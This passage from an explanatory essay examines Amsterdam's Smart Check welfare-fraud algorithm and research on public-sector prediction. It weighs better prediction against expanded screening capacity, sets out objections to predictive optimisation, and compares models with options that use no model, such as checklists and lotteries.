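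Some of these concerns could become objectives. The city could count how many people a model profiles, or survey applicants about whether they trust the welfare office. But someone who believes that profiling welfare applicants violates their rights is proposing a constraint that rules out every version of Smart Check, however accurate or equal. De Zwart's alternative would not have appeared on the front either, because every point on the front was a way of finding incorrect applications, and his proposal had a different aim.

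Amsterdam's decision to stop was not a rejection of algorithms in general. A month earlier, the city's executive had written that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable, and gave cars that scan number plates to check parking payments as a useful example (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

### Model assumptions and public decisions

*Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, identifies five ways the assumptions of standard machine learning don't fit public decisions. Three concern the data: conditions change, labels are biased, and past decisions determine which cases have labels. The other two concern how an agency uses the predictions, because it has competing objectives and its staff decide how to act on a score.

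Smart Check had all five problems. The real applications differed from the training cases. The labels were investigators' opinions, and the city had them only for people it had already chosen to investigate. Its fairness measures conflicted. Staff had to check each flag, so the result depended on how much they trusted the score. The city trained them not to rely on it too heavily.

The paper recommends modelling the outcomes of decisions, not only improving predictive accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly argues that developers need a theory of change, an account of how a prediction will lead to a better result. Amsterdam's theory was that catching incorrect applications early would keep people from having to repay benefits later and falling into debt. Counting correct flags does not test this. The city would have had to compare later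 debts among similar applicants with and without an early investigation.

It is hard to say how typical Amsterdam's experience is. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still rare. Amsterdam was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests itself, returning only the totals, because privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records.

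### Better predictions or more capacity

City councillor Elisabeth IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money for Smart Check could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. If an employee costs €80,000 a year, the total would have paid for nearly seven people for one year.

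Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues provide a way to make this comparison in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. An agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can screen a share α. The value V of its system is the share of the worst-off that it screens, which is the same as recall. The prediction-access ratio is

PAR = (gain in V from more screening) / (gain in V from better prediction).

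The agency should expand screening if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the improvement in prediction, is less than this ratio.

In their mathematical model, outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, so V depends only on α, β and R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 200 of every 1,000 people, can screen 200 and makes predictions with an R² of 0.25. The table shows the model's value of V if the agency raises either R² or its screening capacity by 20 percentage points.

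| | People screened | Worst-off found | Others screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 87 | 113 |
| Better prediction (R² of 0.45) | 200 | 109 | 91 |
| More capacity | 400 | 138 | 262 |

Expanding capacity would identify 51 more of the worst-off, and improving prediction would identify 22 more. Expanding capacity is therefore the better investment unless it costs more than about 2.4 times as much as improving prediction.

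Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because a small improvement in R² helps most when the predictions explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find. In between, expanding screening capacity usually helps more than improving the predictions, and its advantage grows rapidly as the share of people the agency can screen approaches zero.

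The test used data on 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 German jobseekers. A model trained on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 predicted how long people who became unemployed in 2015 would take to find work. It explained only 15% of the variation, which is normal for predictions of this kind. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening 10% of jobseekers found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen roughly 40% of jobseekers.

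The researchers also tried a decision tree with four levels of questions, which would fit on a sheet of paper. It reduced the share found by 1% to 8%, depending on capacity. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and caseworkers would find the tree much easier to explain.

A percentage point of R² and a percentage point of capacity can have very different costs, so a ratio above 1 does not by itself show that capacity is the better investment. Screening another 10% of German jobseekers would take many staff every year, but raising R² from 0.15 to 0.25 may be impossible at any price if the available records contain little information about who will find work. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) extends the approach to other design choices and points out that agencies do not always collect data on the cost of prediction.

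The result also depends on the assumption that screening does no harm. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), an earlier paper by Perdomo, argues that when a programme helps most people who receive it, expanding access is worthwhile in itself, while prediction is only a means to an end. But if the table described welfare investigations, extra capacity would raise the number of people investigated needlessly from 113 to 262, while better prediction would reduce it to 91. The result therefore supports expanding personal contact and help with applications in Amsterdam, but not investigations.

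Both investments in the table apply to an agency that ranks individuals, but the agency could instead direct help to whole schools or neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals works better than targeting whole units like these only when inequality between these units is low and the budget is high. If need is concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, an agency with little money may do better by helping everyone there.

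### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise a more general objection in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight in detail, including the hospital software that predicted costs.

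Their seven objections follow a system from design to use:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The target may not match what the agency cares about, as with the cost of health care.
- The people a model scores may differ from those in its training data. In some US jurisdictions that used one bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data, so its thresholds led judges to detain too many people.
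- Life outcomes are hard to predict, whatever the method.
- Equalising a statistic between groups can leave deeper inequality in place or make it worse.
- A real chance to appeal takes staff time, which reduces the savings that justified the system.
- People change their behaviour in response to the rule. If patients expected to live longest after a transplant had priority for kidneys, some would have less reason to protect their own kidneys while young.

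Wang and colleagues argue that because these problems are so common and hard to fix, critics should not have to prove harm in each case. In their view, developers and agencies should have to show that a system avoids the problems, and should not deploy it if they can't. In the 2023 draft, they called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 version, they argue instead that it fails on its own terms because it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

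Defenders reply that the alternatives are often worse. Wang and colleagues discuss a paper by Johnson and Zhang, who compare prediction with bureaucratic rules such as "households below this income with at least two children". Officials rarely state precisely what such rules are for or test whether they work, and interest groups can lobby to have their own category added. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but respond that officials could test their rules too, and that simple scoring formulas worked out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

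Another defence, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only to know whether it will rain, because carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no policy problem this simple. Welfare checks come close in one respect, since an investigation does not change whether an application was correct when submitted. But the decision to investigate also depends on how the investigation affects the applicant, which a prediction of errors leaves out.

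Smart Check falls outside the definition because its developers trained it on investigators' past judgements rather than on future events. The tax-audit models also fall outside it because they predict errors that taxpayers have already made. Several of the objections still apply to Smart Check, including those about the target, the training data and appeals. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls" when people challenged a mistake.

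The evidence supports using the objections as a list of things to check more than as a verdict on every system. A new target removed most of one measured bias in the hospital software, and the simulated bail rule did better than judges on several measures. Placing the burden of proof on agencies is reasonable because they have the data and the people they score usually do not. But agencies should test their existing practices in the same way. Otherwise they can reject a model for bias and return to a process with a similar bias, as Amsterdam did.

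Zezulka and Genin (2025) add the condition that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, meaning reasons that most people would accept as a plausible basis for action. Accuracy tests cannot check this. Smart Check could show an applicant that several recorded addresses had raised the score, but that explanation would not establish whether moving house often is an acceptable reason to investigate someone.

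### Options without a model

An agency that compares models only with other models has already decided to use one. Moon and Guha cite an argument for treating public algorithms as policy interventions and judging them in the setting where an agency uses them. Under that approach, Amsterdam would have compared Smart Check with its caseworkers, with caseworkers trained to correct their known biases, with a short written checklist, with random checks, and with spending the same money to help people complete their applications correctly.

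Options without a model are not automatically better. If the city had investigated a random 7% of the 1,600 applications in the pilot, it would have checked 112 people and found about three fraudulent applications. This would have spread the burden evenly, but nearly all of it would have fallen on honest people. When help is scarce, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* suggests drawing lots among people who meet basic conditions, and studying how well this works as carefully as researchers study predictions.

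The number of home visits should also vary between the options. A model with 100 visits may cost the same as a checklist with 130, and comparing both at 100 would hide the 30 extra visits the checklist allows. The agency should remove any option that fails a constraint, such as a legal ban on profiling, before it compares the rest. Whoever decides on that constraint should do so early. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development, and its members never received an exact figure for its cost.
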